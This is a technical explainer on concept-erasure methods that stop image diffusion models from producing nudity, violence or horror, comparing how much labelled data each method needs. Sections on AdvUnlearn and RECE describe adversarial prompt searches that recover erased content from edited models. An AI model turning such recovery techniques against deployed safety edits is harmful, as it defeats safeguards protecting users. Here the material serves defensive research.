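# How much labelled data concept-editing methods need to remove unsafe content from generative models

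## What are concept-editing methods, and what counts as supervision?

Concept editing, which most of the literature calls concept erasure, is a family of techniques for stopping a trained image or video generator from producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity, gore or the style of a living artist. The techniques change either some of the model's parameters or the way it runs. According to Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the goal is that a prompt naming the target concept no longer yields an image typical of it. Prompts about other things should work as before.

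The two older remedies are to retrain the model without the offending pictures or to filter prompts and finished images. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that retraining costs too much and weakens the model overall, and that filtering leaves the unwanted knowledge in the model, where users can still get at it.

Authors disagree about what counts as "erasure". *Obliviate* (2026) reserves the word for permanent changes to a model's weights and classes SLD and SAFREE, which intervene while the model runs, as steering. Kim and Qi include both kinds of method. The broader definition is more useful for a question about labelled data because someone has to specify the target in either case. Supervision is everything that people or other models must supply to specify what a method should remove and what it should keep. How much supervision a method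 needs depends on how the generator works.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Researchers run most of these tests on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. It is a latent diffusion model, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and it has three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can turn it back into a picture. A text encoder, usually the text half of OpenAI's CLIP, converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of one). A large network called the U-Net does the generating and works only on latents.

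The U-Net learns by predicting noise. During training the developers take the latent of a captioned picture, mix in random noise, and train the network to predict the noise they added. Write $z_t$ for the noisy latent at step $t$, $\tau(y)$ for the encoded caption and $\epsilon$ for the noise. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2 .$$

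To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise in it and removes some. The autoencoder then turns the resulting clean latent into an image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 40 denoising steps per image in their benchmark of 13 erasure methods, *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

The prompt enters through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Each location in the latent produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the three sets of vectors and $d$ for their dimension, the layer computes

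$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

The softmax turns the match between a location's query and each token's key into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A location that matches the token "dog" therefore receives mostly the value vector for "dog". Two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compute the keys and values from the encoded text. They are the only parts of the layer that act directly on the prompt, which makes them an obvious place to edit.

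One more mechanism matters, because several erasure methods run it in reverse. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by randomly replacing the condition with a null token during training. In a text-to-image model an empty caption can play that part, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. At generation time the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

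$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t).$$

Kim and Qi write the same rule with a guidance scale $\alpha$, which equals $1+w$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\,].$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. At $\alpha = 1$ the rule returns the ordinary prompted prediction, and at $\alpha = 3$ the result is three times as far from the unprompted prediction as the prompted one is. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. *Generative Models* (2026) describes this trade-off as standard.

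Now let $c$ be an unwanted concept and put a minus sign before the bracket. The prediction moves away from the concept. ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), builds this into the weights. It trains a copy of the U-Net so that, given the prompt $c$, its prediction matches

$$\epsilon^*_{\varnothing} - \eta\,[\,\epsilon^*_{c} - \epsilon^*_{\varnothing}\,].$$

Here $\epsilon^*_{c}$ and $\epsilon^*_{\varnothing}$ are the predictions that a frozen copy of the original model makes for the noisy latent $x_t$, with the prompt and without it, and $\eta$ sets the strength. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) points out that the frozen copy supplies every training target from a text description alone. Nobody collects a picture. The generator already contains an association between the word and what the word looks like, and the subtraction extracts it. This is why a bare name can be enough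 supervision, at least for concepts that the text encoder and the U-Net represent well.

### Where an edit can act

An edit can act at any stage from the training data to the finished image. Chen and colleagues report that GLIDE's developers removed every image containing people from the training data, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was retrained on images filtered by a classifier. Weight edits change the cross-attention matrices, other parts of the U-Net or the text encoder. Methods such as SAFREE leave all weights unchanged and alter the encoded prompt before it reaches the U-Net. SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion) adjusts the guidance at each denoising step to steer the image away from unsafe concepts. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4 acts on the finished image, blacking it out if it is explicit.

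The stage at which a method intervenes affects which generators it works with. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, both newer than the usual test models, have no separate cross-attention layers. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that edits aimed at those layers do not transfer directly, and that attempts to transfer them remove the target only partly. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) avoids the problem by editing only the CLIP text encoder, which Flux also uses, and swapping in the edited encoder without further training. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore better evidence of what supervision a method needs than of whether the same edit will work on a current model.

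Published taxonomies mostly divide methods along these lines. Kim and Qi sort methods by how they compute the change (gradient fine-tuning, a closed-form solution, or intervention at run time) and then by component. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, add semantic scope, which separates methods for one explicit concept from methods for many. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) names ESD as the first erasure method for these models and also describes a progression from single to multiple concepts.

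Papers do not always agree on how to classify a method. Kim and Qi classify MACE, which can remove up to 100 concepts, as a closed-form method, while Chen and colleagues classify it as a fine-tuning method. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls it a hybrid, because it trains a small adapter for each concept and then fuses the adapters by formula.

Of these surveys and benchmarks, only Chen and colleagues' has a separate column for required data, and it distinguishes little more than text from text plus images. Images that the generator produces would go in the same cell as images that a person has to find and label, so the column is too coarse for estimating how much labelling a new category will need.

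### The kinds of supervision, from least to most

The minimum supervision is the name of the concept to remove. ESD can start from the single word "nudity", and SLD also takes only words, but someone still has to choose them. Chen and colleagues chose 14 keywords to cover nudity, violence and horror, including "seductive", "corpse" and "distorted face". A content policy would be unlikely to define those categories with the same list.

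Many methods want more text: an anchor concept, the harmless thing to which the target should now lead, and a preserve list of concepts to leave alone. The closed-form edit UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), shows what each piece does. In the notation of *SPEED* (2025), the edit looks for a change $\Delta$ to a matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta C_0 \rVert^2 ,$$

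where the columns of $C_1$ are the encoded targets, those of $C_*$ their anchors and those of $C_0$ the preserved concepts. The first term makes "nudity" produce what the anchor used to produce. The second penalises any effect on the preserve list. If the user names nothing to preserve, the method can still hold back change equally in all directions, and it then reduces to an earlier method, TIME, with no special protection for the target's neighbours.

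The list of concepts to preserve grows with the number of concepts to erase. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) also protects supertypes, the broader classes to which the erased concepts belong. Language models now write some of the prompts. *TEA* (2026), which retrains only the text encoder, used GPT-5.3 Instant to generate both its concept prompts and its anchor prompts.

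The next kind of supervision is images that the generator makes itself. For the methods in their benchmark that learn from images, Chen and colleagues generated 600 images from the same 14 keywords, so the human contribution was still a word list. However, a prompt is an unreliable label for the image it produces. When the same team had annotators check images from four sets of prompts associated with unsafe content, the annotators found nudity, violence or horror in only 42.30% of the images. Those prompts came from outside collections and were not written as training labels, so keyword prompts may well do better. Even so, some of the unchecked images that a method learns from will not show the target concept.

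Using collected and labelled images removes that doubt but requires human work, though very few images may be enough. Xie and colleagues describe Few-shot Unlearning as adjusting layers of the text encoder with four real images per concept. It works for well-localised concepts but works poorly for abstract ones such as "freedom", presumably because four photographs cannot define them well.

A matched pair is a safe and an unsafe example that differ only in the content to be removed. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) gives the pair "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Subtracting one encoding from the other largely cancels the man and leaves mostly the violence. Averaging such differences over many pairs gives a direction for the whole category, and the safe half of each pair also indicates where the edited prompt should end up. Some methods pair images as well as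 texts. Safe-CLIP trains on quadruplets, each made up of a safe caption, an unsafe caption and an image for each caption. Kim and Qi note that retraining a text encoder this way requires an extensive and carefully curated dataset. The curator can be a language model, though, as in *Latent Guard*, where one wrote most of the collection of 723 harmful concepts and 226,104 prompts.

A trained detector usually requires the most supervision, because someone has already labelled examples of every category it recognises. DALL·E 3, according to Chen and colleagues, relies on separate classifiers for several kinds of unsafe content. But some detectors need less supervision. Chen and colleagues also tested a visual question-answering model that needs only a written description of what to look for, and it was accurate enough that they adopted it as their judge. A developer who can use an existing model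 like this has less work to do for each new category than one who must write matched pairs. The model's original training still relied on labels, but the developer doesn't have to supply new ones for each category.

### Supervision in tuning and checking

Papers tend to describe the input to a method and stop there. Two further demands arise in practice.

Tuning a method's settings can also require supervision. Chen and colleagues tested the text-only fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, giving them all the same keywords and keeping the settings recommended in the original papers. They scored each method by erasure proportion, the percentage reduction in unsafe images relative to the unedited model. ESD-u, a variant of ESD that trains the layers outside cross-attention, scored 5.44%, compared with 26.09% for UCE and 70.58% for AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training. The team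 suspects that fine-tuning methods, especially ESD-u, depend on settings specific to each concept. The results don't confirm this, because the methods differ in much more than their settings. If the team is right, a method that nominally needs only one word also needs a search for the learning rate and strength that suit that word, and a person or program to evaluate the trial images.

SLD is a clearer example of the same point because only the strength changes between its presets. The medium, strong and maximum presets removed 58.43%, 80.22% and 91.81% of unsafe images in the benchmark, while a standard score for how well pictures match ordinary captions fell from 25.47 to 24.66 and then 23.75. No formula picks the preset, so a person has to decide how much damage to ordinary images is tolerable.

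Evaluating a concept-editing method also takes labelled data. Kim and Qi define the usual measure of success as the fraction of outputs in which a classifier still finds the erased concept, so each concept needs a classifier. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, works for nudity but not for violence or horror. To choose a judge for all three themes, Chen and colleagues had three experts annotate each of 8,015 generated images and took the majority vote. They also relabelled I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 unsafe-content prompts, because they found its existing labels inconsistent. Evaluation required human labels even for the method with the least supervision in the benchmark, which needed only a list of words.

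### Three questions that "training-free" runs together

Concept-editing methods differ in whether a new concept requires gradient training, whether they rely on examples as well as names, and when the list of concepts becomes fixed. These properties are easy to confuse, but they vary independently, and the popular label "training-free" describes only the first.

In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) present CALM as a training-free safeguard. It leaves the generator untouched but depends on a fixed bank of matched unsafe and benign texts, sorted by category, that a language model wrote beforehand. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise uses a pack of exemplars, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a bank of prototypes covering seven harm categories.

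Latent Guard blocks prompts and does not alter images, so it is more a detector than an editing method, although Kim and Qi include it in their survey. They describe it as fine-tuning the CLIP text encoder, but Liu and colleagues, who developed it, report that the encoder stays frozen and that they train only a small layer on top of it, using generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. After that single round of training, an operator can add or remove blocked concepts by editing a list of words.

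| Method | Gradient training for a new concept? | Examples beyond names? | When is the list of concepts fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Yes | No | At each training run |
| UCE | No, a formula gives the new weights | No, but anchors and a preserve list | At each edit |
| SLD | No | No | At run time, in words |
| CALM | No | Yes, matched texts | When the bank of pairs is written |
| Few-shot Unlearning | Yes | Yes, four real images | At each training run |
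| Latent Guard | No, one round at the start | Yes, generated prompts, for that round only | At run time, in words |

The last column probably matters most for a team whose content policy changes often. ESD needs no examples but requires more training for each addition. Latent Guard needed tens of thousands of prompts once, but new terms can then be added without retraining.

### Two senses of "open-vocabulary"

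A method with an open list is open-vocabulary in the sense that it accepts any concept a person can put into words. Liu and colleagues give the example of a new American president's name after an election, which a conventional prompt classifier could not block without retraining. They evaluated Latent Guard on 145 concepts that were not used in its training, but an operator still has to add each concept to the list before the system can look for it.

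The stronger sense is coverage of concepts that nobody named, including categories of harmful image that no policy writer had thought of. Latent Guard's synonym test tests this only to a limited extent, because its prompts express listed concepts in words that are not on the list. Covering a whole new category is much harder. Park and colleagues tested this on encoded prompts. They fitted one general "unsafe" signal to six categories of harm and measured how much of a seventh it captured. The signal captured far less of the seventh than of the six, and giving it more dimensions did not close the gap.

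## Which methods need only the name of the concept?

Strictly speaking, almost no method needs only the name. ESD comes closest, because it can edit a model's weights from the single word "nudity". SPM, AdvUnlearn, UCE and two successors of UCE also start from a name and need no pictures, but each takes further text, such as a harmless replacement for the target or a list of things to leave alone. That text is easy to write for one artist's style but much harder for a category like horror, where the outcome of the edit depends heavily on it.

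### ESD and its frozen teacher

ESD's training target follows from a statement about probabilities. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* starts from the aim of making an image $x$ less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Here $P_{\theta^*}$ is the distribution of images from the frozen original model, and $\eta$ sets the strength. The denominator seems to call for a classifier that has learned from labelled images how likely $x$ is to show $c$. Bayes' rule removes that need. It turns $P(c\mid x)$ into $P(x\mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$, and the generator already has estimates for images with the prompt and without it. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

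$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)] .$$

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates such a gradient, up to a scaling factor. Replacing each gradient with a prediction gives the training target from the previous section, which is the unprompted prediction minus $\eta$ times the difference that the prompt makes.

Ordinary training needs a picture because the model learns to predict the noise that the developers mixed into it. ESD needs no picture because it computes the training target from the frozen copy's predictions. At each step, the copy in training partly denoises random noise under the prompt "nudity". The frozen copy then predicts the noise in the resulting latent twice, once with the prompt and once without. The formula combines the two predictions into a target, and a gradient step moves the trained copy's prediction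 towards it. ESD's developers ran 1,000 such steps, each on a single latent. *CRCE* (2025) classes the procedure as self-distillation, since the teacher (the frozen copy) and the student (the trained copy) begin as the same model.

The concept's name doesn't determine which weights to train. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the words in the prompt. ESD-u trains the rest of the U-Net and acts regardless of the prompt. When the target was Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed features of other painters' styles, while ESD-x mostly preserved them. The developers chose ESD-u for nudity because many prompts in the I2P collection lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u with $\eta=1$ cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134 across the whole collection.

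*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes that nudity requires ESD-u. A related method, SDD, reduced nudity well below the ESD-x level while training only the cross-attention layers. SDD trains the model's prediction for the concept to match its prediction for an empty prompt. The paper speculates that negative guidance is a poor training target for a concept as common as nudity.

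Negative guidance also steers the model away from a concept without specifying what should appear in its place. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with completely unrelated content and to disturb other concepts. In the original ESD experiments, removing "French horn" with ESD-u lowered a classifier's recognition rate for French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%. The average for nine other object classes, which the training did not explicitly preserve, also fell from 75.8% to 49.4%.

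### SPM: one small adapter per concept

SPM addresses both gaps with a little more text and a different place to store the edit. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the original weights alone and attach a very small adapter to each edited layer. A layer that used to compute $y = Wx$ now computes

$$y = Wx + (v_{reg}^{T}x)\,v_{sig} .$$

The product $v_{reg}^{T}x$ is a single number that sets how strongly the erasing signal, the vector $v_{sig}$, acts on the input $x$. Training adjusts only $v_{reg}$ and $v_{sig}$, which add about 0.05% to the size of the model.

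The user names a target and a surrogate, which is SPM's word for an anchor. Training pulls the adapted model's prediction for the target towards

$$\epsilon(c_{sur}) - \eta\,[\epsilon(c_{tar}) - \epsilon(c_{sur})] .$$

With an empty prompt as the surrogate, this is ESD's target again. A more specific surrogate gives the edit somewhere to go.

To protect other content, SPM uses random sampling instead of a written preserve list. During training it draws points from the space of text encodings and penalises any change in the model's predictions for them. The chance of drawing a point $c$ is proportional to $(1-|\cos(c,c_{tar})|)^{\alpha}$, where the cosine measures similarity to the target. Most of the protection therefore goes to distant concepts rather than near neighbours, which is deliberate because synonyms of the target should change with it. But the rule doesn't distinguish synonyms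 from harmless neighbours. Swimwear is presumably close to nudity, so this sampling does little to protect it when a policy permits it. The sampling does save preparation time. Lyu and colleagues put the image generation for Selective Amnesia, a method that rehearses what it should keep, at more than 80 GPU hours.

SPM also uses the concept's name when the model runs, scaling each adapter by how closely the user's prompt matches the name. The scale is either the cosine similarity between their encodings or the fraction of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt, whichever is larger. Lyu and colleagues added the token score because a long prompt ending "in the style of Van Gogh" had a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh". With the token score, the adapter works at full strength on that prompt. If a prompt implies nudity without using the word, the adapter's strength depends on the similarity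 score alone.

### AdvUnlearn: searching for other names

An edit that blocks one word may leave other routes to the same pictures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, automate the search for those routes and train against what the search finds. AdvUnlearn alternates between an attack and a defence. The attack looks for an altered prompt $c'$, close to the target $c_e$, that makes the edited model behave as the original did:

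$$\min_{c'}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c') - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta_o$ marks the original model. The defence then applies the ESD loss to the prompt that the attack found. One name from a person thus grows into many prompts that nobody had to write, although all of them stay within a limited number of token changes from the starting point.

More thorough removal did more damage. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity from the ESD-edited model in 73.24% of cases. Adding adversarial training to ESD reduced this to 43.48%. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, rose from 18.18 to 26.48. The unedited model scored 16.7. The researchers' remedy was more text. They curated a set of ordinary prompts, the retain set, and added a penalty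 for any change in the model's predictions on them:

$$\ell = \ell_{ESD}(\theta,c^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_o}(x_t\mid\tilde c)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $c^*$ is the adversarial prompt, $\tilde c$ is a prompt from the retain set, and $\gamma$ balances the two aims. The retain prompts add little labelling work because they need no unsafe examples or labels for the target category, but someone still has to decide what ordinary use of the model looks like.

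Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that applying this training to the text encoder rather than the U-Net made the model more resistant to attack and did less damage to ordinary images. The edited encoder can replace the original in other diffusion models, so one round of training can serve several generators.

### UCE: an edit by formula

UCE dispenses with training steps. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* treats the edit as a least-squares problem, the same kind of calculation that fits a line through points. The objective, given in the previous section, adds up two kinds of squared error: each target's distance from what its anchor used to produce, and any change in a preserved concept. Let $E$ be the list of targets, with text vectors $c_i$ and anchors $c_i^*$, let $P$ be the preserve list, with vectors $c_j$, and let $W^{old}$ be the original matrix. Setting the derivative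 of the total with respect to the new matrix $W$ to zero and collecting terms gives the answer directly:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{old}c_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{old}c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1} .$$

UCE applies this formula to the key and value matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, in the cross-attention layers. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the existing weights and the text encoder, so UCE doesn't need to generate any images. In *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) timed UCE at 1.2 seconds and ESD at 3,720 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card.

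The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole text space, which a short list can't do. UCE therefore adds a penalty for departing from the old matrix along each coordinate axis. Later papers often write this penalty as a third term, $\lambda\lVert W-W^{old}\rVert^2$. *Empty SPACE* (2026) modifies the method to produce a sparse matrix, but it keeps that term and still requires the same three lists of targets, anchors and preserved concepts.

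### A preserve list at work

A two-dimensional example shows how much the lists matter. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The old matrix is the identity, so it leaves every vector unchanged. The target, say "nudity", is $(1,0)$, and its anchor is $(0,0)$. The preserve list has one entry, say "swimwear", which is $(0.6,0.8)$ and partly overlaps with the target.

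Because the anchor is zero, only the preserved concept contributes to the first bracket of the formula:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0.75\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends $(1,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and leaves $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, as the lists required. But an unlisted concept at $(0.8,0.6)$, which we can call "classical sculpture", moves to $(0.45,0.6)$ and loses almost half of its first coordinate.

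The results change with the preserve list even though the target and its anchor stay the same:

| Preserve list | Target (1, 0) goes to | "Swimwear" (0.6, 0.8) goes to | "Sculpture" (0.8, 0.6) goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, with a very weak pull towards the old matrix | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6) |
| Swimwear | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.45, 0.6) |
| Swimwear and sculpture | (0.07, 0) | (0.76, 0.8) | (0.59, 0.6) |

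With an empty preserve list, both neighbours, swimwear and sculpture, lose their first coordinate. Listing only swimwear preserves it completely and sculpture partly. Listing both imposes three constraints, but the matrix can satisfy only two. As a result, a little of the target remains, sculpture still shifts, and swimwear, which was fully preserved when listed alone, shifts too. A preserve list is therefore a form of supervision, because someone has to judge which neighbours of the forbidden concept matter, and the target's name doesn't include that information.

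The preserve lists used in practice can be long. When UCE erased ten artists from Stable Diffusion, it had to preserve about 500 others to keep the styles of artists on neither list close to the original. Artists may be an unfavourable case because so many of their styles resemble one another. For ten object classes, including golf balls and parachutes, UCE used no preserve list, and average accuracy on the other classes didn't fall. The need for a list seems to depend on how many similar concepts the target has. Nudity is similar to medical images, sculpture, swimwear and breastfeeding, so it probably needs a list too.

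### What RECE and double projections add

The matrix in the example also shows why UCE can leave a way back. Although it sends the target to zero, its second column still contains 0.75, so the first coordinate can reappear from an input that has none. RECE, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, finds such inputs by formula. Given the original vector $c$ for "nudity", it looks for a vector $c'$ that makes the edited matrices $W_i^{new}$ imitate what the old ones did with $c$:

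$$c' = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{new\,T}W_i^{new}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{new\,T}W_i^{old}\Big)c .$$

In the two-dimensional case, with swimwear as the only preserved concept and $\lambda=0.1$, this gives $c'=(0,\,0.45)$. The edited matrix maps $c'$ to $(0.34,\,0.45)$, so about a third of the erased coordinate has returned. RECE adds $c'$ to the targets, applies UCE's formula again and repeats the search. The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ small, because erasing large recovered vectors damaged unrelated images.

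Like AdvUnlearn, RECE removes more of a concept using only its name, but it takes just 3.4 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a nudity detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts before editing, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. However, the search has no built-in stopping rule. Gong and colleagues generated a picture from the recovered vector in each round and saw nudity up to the third. They stopped there because further rounds would have harmed the model without removing more nudity. For artistic styles, they used one round and a much smaller $\lambda$. They chose both settings by hand for each category, with generated images to guide them.

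The double-projection method of 2026 tackles the compromise in the last row of the table. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, turn preservation from a preference into a constraint. If the columns of $C_{pres}$ are the preserved vectors, the change $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W\,C_{pres}=0$. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span all directions at right angles to the preserved concepts. For one target $c$ with anchor $c^*$, the smallest permitted change is then

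$$\Delta W = \frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,x^T}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,U^T, \qquad x = U^Tc ,$$

where $W_0$ is the old matrix.

The method's other projection chooses the anchor. The user supplies a set of safe concepts, and the anchor becomes the part of the target that lies in the space they span. With swimwear as the only safe and only preserved concept, the anchor for $(1,0)$ is $(0.36,0.48)$, and the new matrix is

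$$\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unlisted sculpture now moves 0.28, compared with 0.35 under UCE. If the user picks $(0,0)$ as the anchor instead, the method returns the same matrix as UCE. The smaller shift therefore comes from using another list, of concepts that someone has judged safe.

A hard constraint can also block the edit. In two dimensions, putting both swimwear and sculpture on the preserve list leaves no direction free, so the method can't remove the target at all. Real text spaces have more dimensions, and for long lists Zhang, Cheng and colleagues keep only the strongest shared directions, which means the guarantee is no longer exact. Even the exact version is imperfect in practice, because the guarantee covers a word's own vector, while the vectors that reach cross-attention also carry information about the word's position in the prompt and the words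 around it.

Flux has no cross-attention layers, so the same team applied the formulas to the text encoders' embedding layers, which also avoids the problem of position. A classifier still recognised the erased objects in 1.0% of images, compared with 23.9% for UCE. This suggests that text-only edits can work on a newer architecture, but the Flux tests covered only objects, not nudity or violence. The Stable Diffusion tests also covered artistic styles.

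### What a name takes for granted

All these methods assume that the text encoder and the generator connect the name with the right pictures. If a word barely changes the prediction, the difference that ESD subtracts is close to zero, which leaves little to train on. UCE likewise computes its edit from the encoder's vectors for the listed words, so a word that the encoder represents badly gives it the wrong target. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) tested ESD-x on offensive words that appear as lettering inside the image. ESD-x suppressed them only slightly at every learning rate, and high rates damaged the model's ability to write meaningful text of any kind. Lettering is a hard case because its offensiveness comes from the word it spells, and the model draws harmless words with the same letters.

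The name must also cover the category's visual range, and "nudity" covers male bodies poorly. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the word alone with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a detector found 89 female body parts in them and one male body part. The edits carried over this bias. On the I2P prompts, UCE removed 82% of female nudity but only 52% of male nudity, and RECE removed 96% and 82%. RECE's search starts from a skewed vector, so it finds more vectors with the same skew. Selective Amnesia removed a larger share of male nudity than of female nudity, so the bias isn't universal, but UCE and RECE would both enforce a general ban on nudity unevenly.

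Erasing an object by name can also leave much of it behind. After ESD-u erased "church", a classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of images, down from 73.8%. The edit had often removed crosses, the most distinctive visual feature, but left the building. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that erasing a generic prompt can also erase its synonyms, so a well-chosen word may remove more than its literal meaning, but a user can only find out how much by looking at the results.

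Anchors, the concepts that replace the erased ones, come from people or other models. UCE's developers replaced an artist's name with "art" and "nudity" with an empty prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) gives "dog" as a possible replacement for "English springer". *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) used ChatGPT to write the anchors for its comparison with UCE. Generating anchors this way takes little work, but it leaves the choice of what users should see instead to a language model.

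The user also has to choose how strong the edit should be, and the concept's name doesn't determine how much damage to other concepts is acceptable. With ESD-u on nudity, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 3 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 88% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 14% to 34%.

Different teams also run the same method differently. The original ESD recipe is 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 steps at ten times that rate. For UCE, the same paper weights the preserve list at 1.0 and the pull towards the old matrix at 0.5, while Gong and colleagues set both at 0.1. Choices like these probably explain some of the variation in published results for the same method.

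### Horror as a test case

Horror probably meets the first requirement. The word is common in the captions of film posters and book covers, so the encoder and the generator should associate it with something, though it is less certain what. Horror includes gore, decaying bodies, distorted faces and menacing figures, which have few visible features in common. If the edit behaves as it did with churches, it may remove the dark palette and the poster look but not a realistic wound in daylight. However, name-based edits work well on artists' styles, which are also abstract, and horror is partly a style, so it might suit these methods better than "humiliation", which has no typical look.

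The closest published evidence comes from word lists. To moderate the categories behind I2P, UCE's developers erased 20 terms together, including "violence", "suffering", "blood", "brutality" and "cruelty". Their list left out "horror", while the 14 keywords that Chen and colleagues chose for their benchmark covered it, so two teams working on overlapping content wrote quite different lists. UCE's score in that benchmark combines horror with nudity and violence, so it doesn't show how well the horror terms worked. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* gave ESD only two names for harmful content, one of which was "bleeding", a word that doesn't cover bloodless violence such as strangling.

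Choosing an anchor for horror is even harder. "Clothed person" is a sensible replacement for "nudity" because it keeps the person and changes only the clothing, but horror has no such counterpart. An empty prompt would work technically, but it doesn't specify whether the model should still generate a Halloween costume, a photograph of surgery or a painting by Goya. Each of those would have to go on the preserve list, so whoever writes the list in effect sets the content policy.

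Using more words can narrow the gap if the frightening part of the picture has a name, as a corpse does. A child standing motionless at the end of a dark corridor may be just as frightening, but a generator has to keep the words "child", "corridor" and "dark".

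## Which methods need images or matched pairs for each category?

Methods that learn from images need from four photographs per concept to a dataset of 195,000 quadruplets, each with two captions and two images. People rarely label this material individually. Usually the generator makes the images, and a prompt, a detector or a language model supplies the labels. This leaves little labelling work for concepts these tools already handle well, but their mistakes also affect the edit.

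Images can capture features of a concept that people wouldn't think to write down, such as the look of a realistic wound. But an image also contains everything else in the frame, and nothing marks which part is objectionable. A matched pair solves this problem by adding a version of the image without the concept, though a person or program has to make that version.

### Generated images and a named anchor

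Concept Ablation trains on pictures without needing any of the target. Its developers, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, have the user name a target and a broader or similar anchor, such as "Grumpy Cat" and "cat". ChatGPT writes 200 prompts containing the anchor, and the generator makes 1,000 images from them. A program then puts the target's name into each prompt. Every training example therefore consists of an image $x$, the anchor prompt $c$ that produced it, and a target prompt $c^*$. Training minimises

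$$\mathbb{E}\; w_t\,\lVert \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)\rVert ,$$

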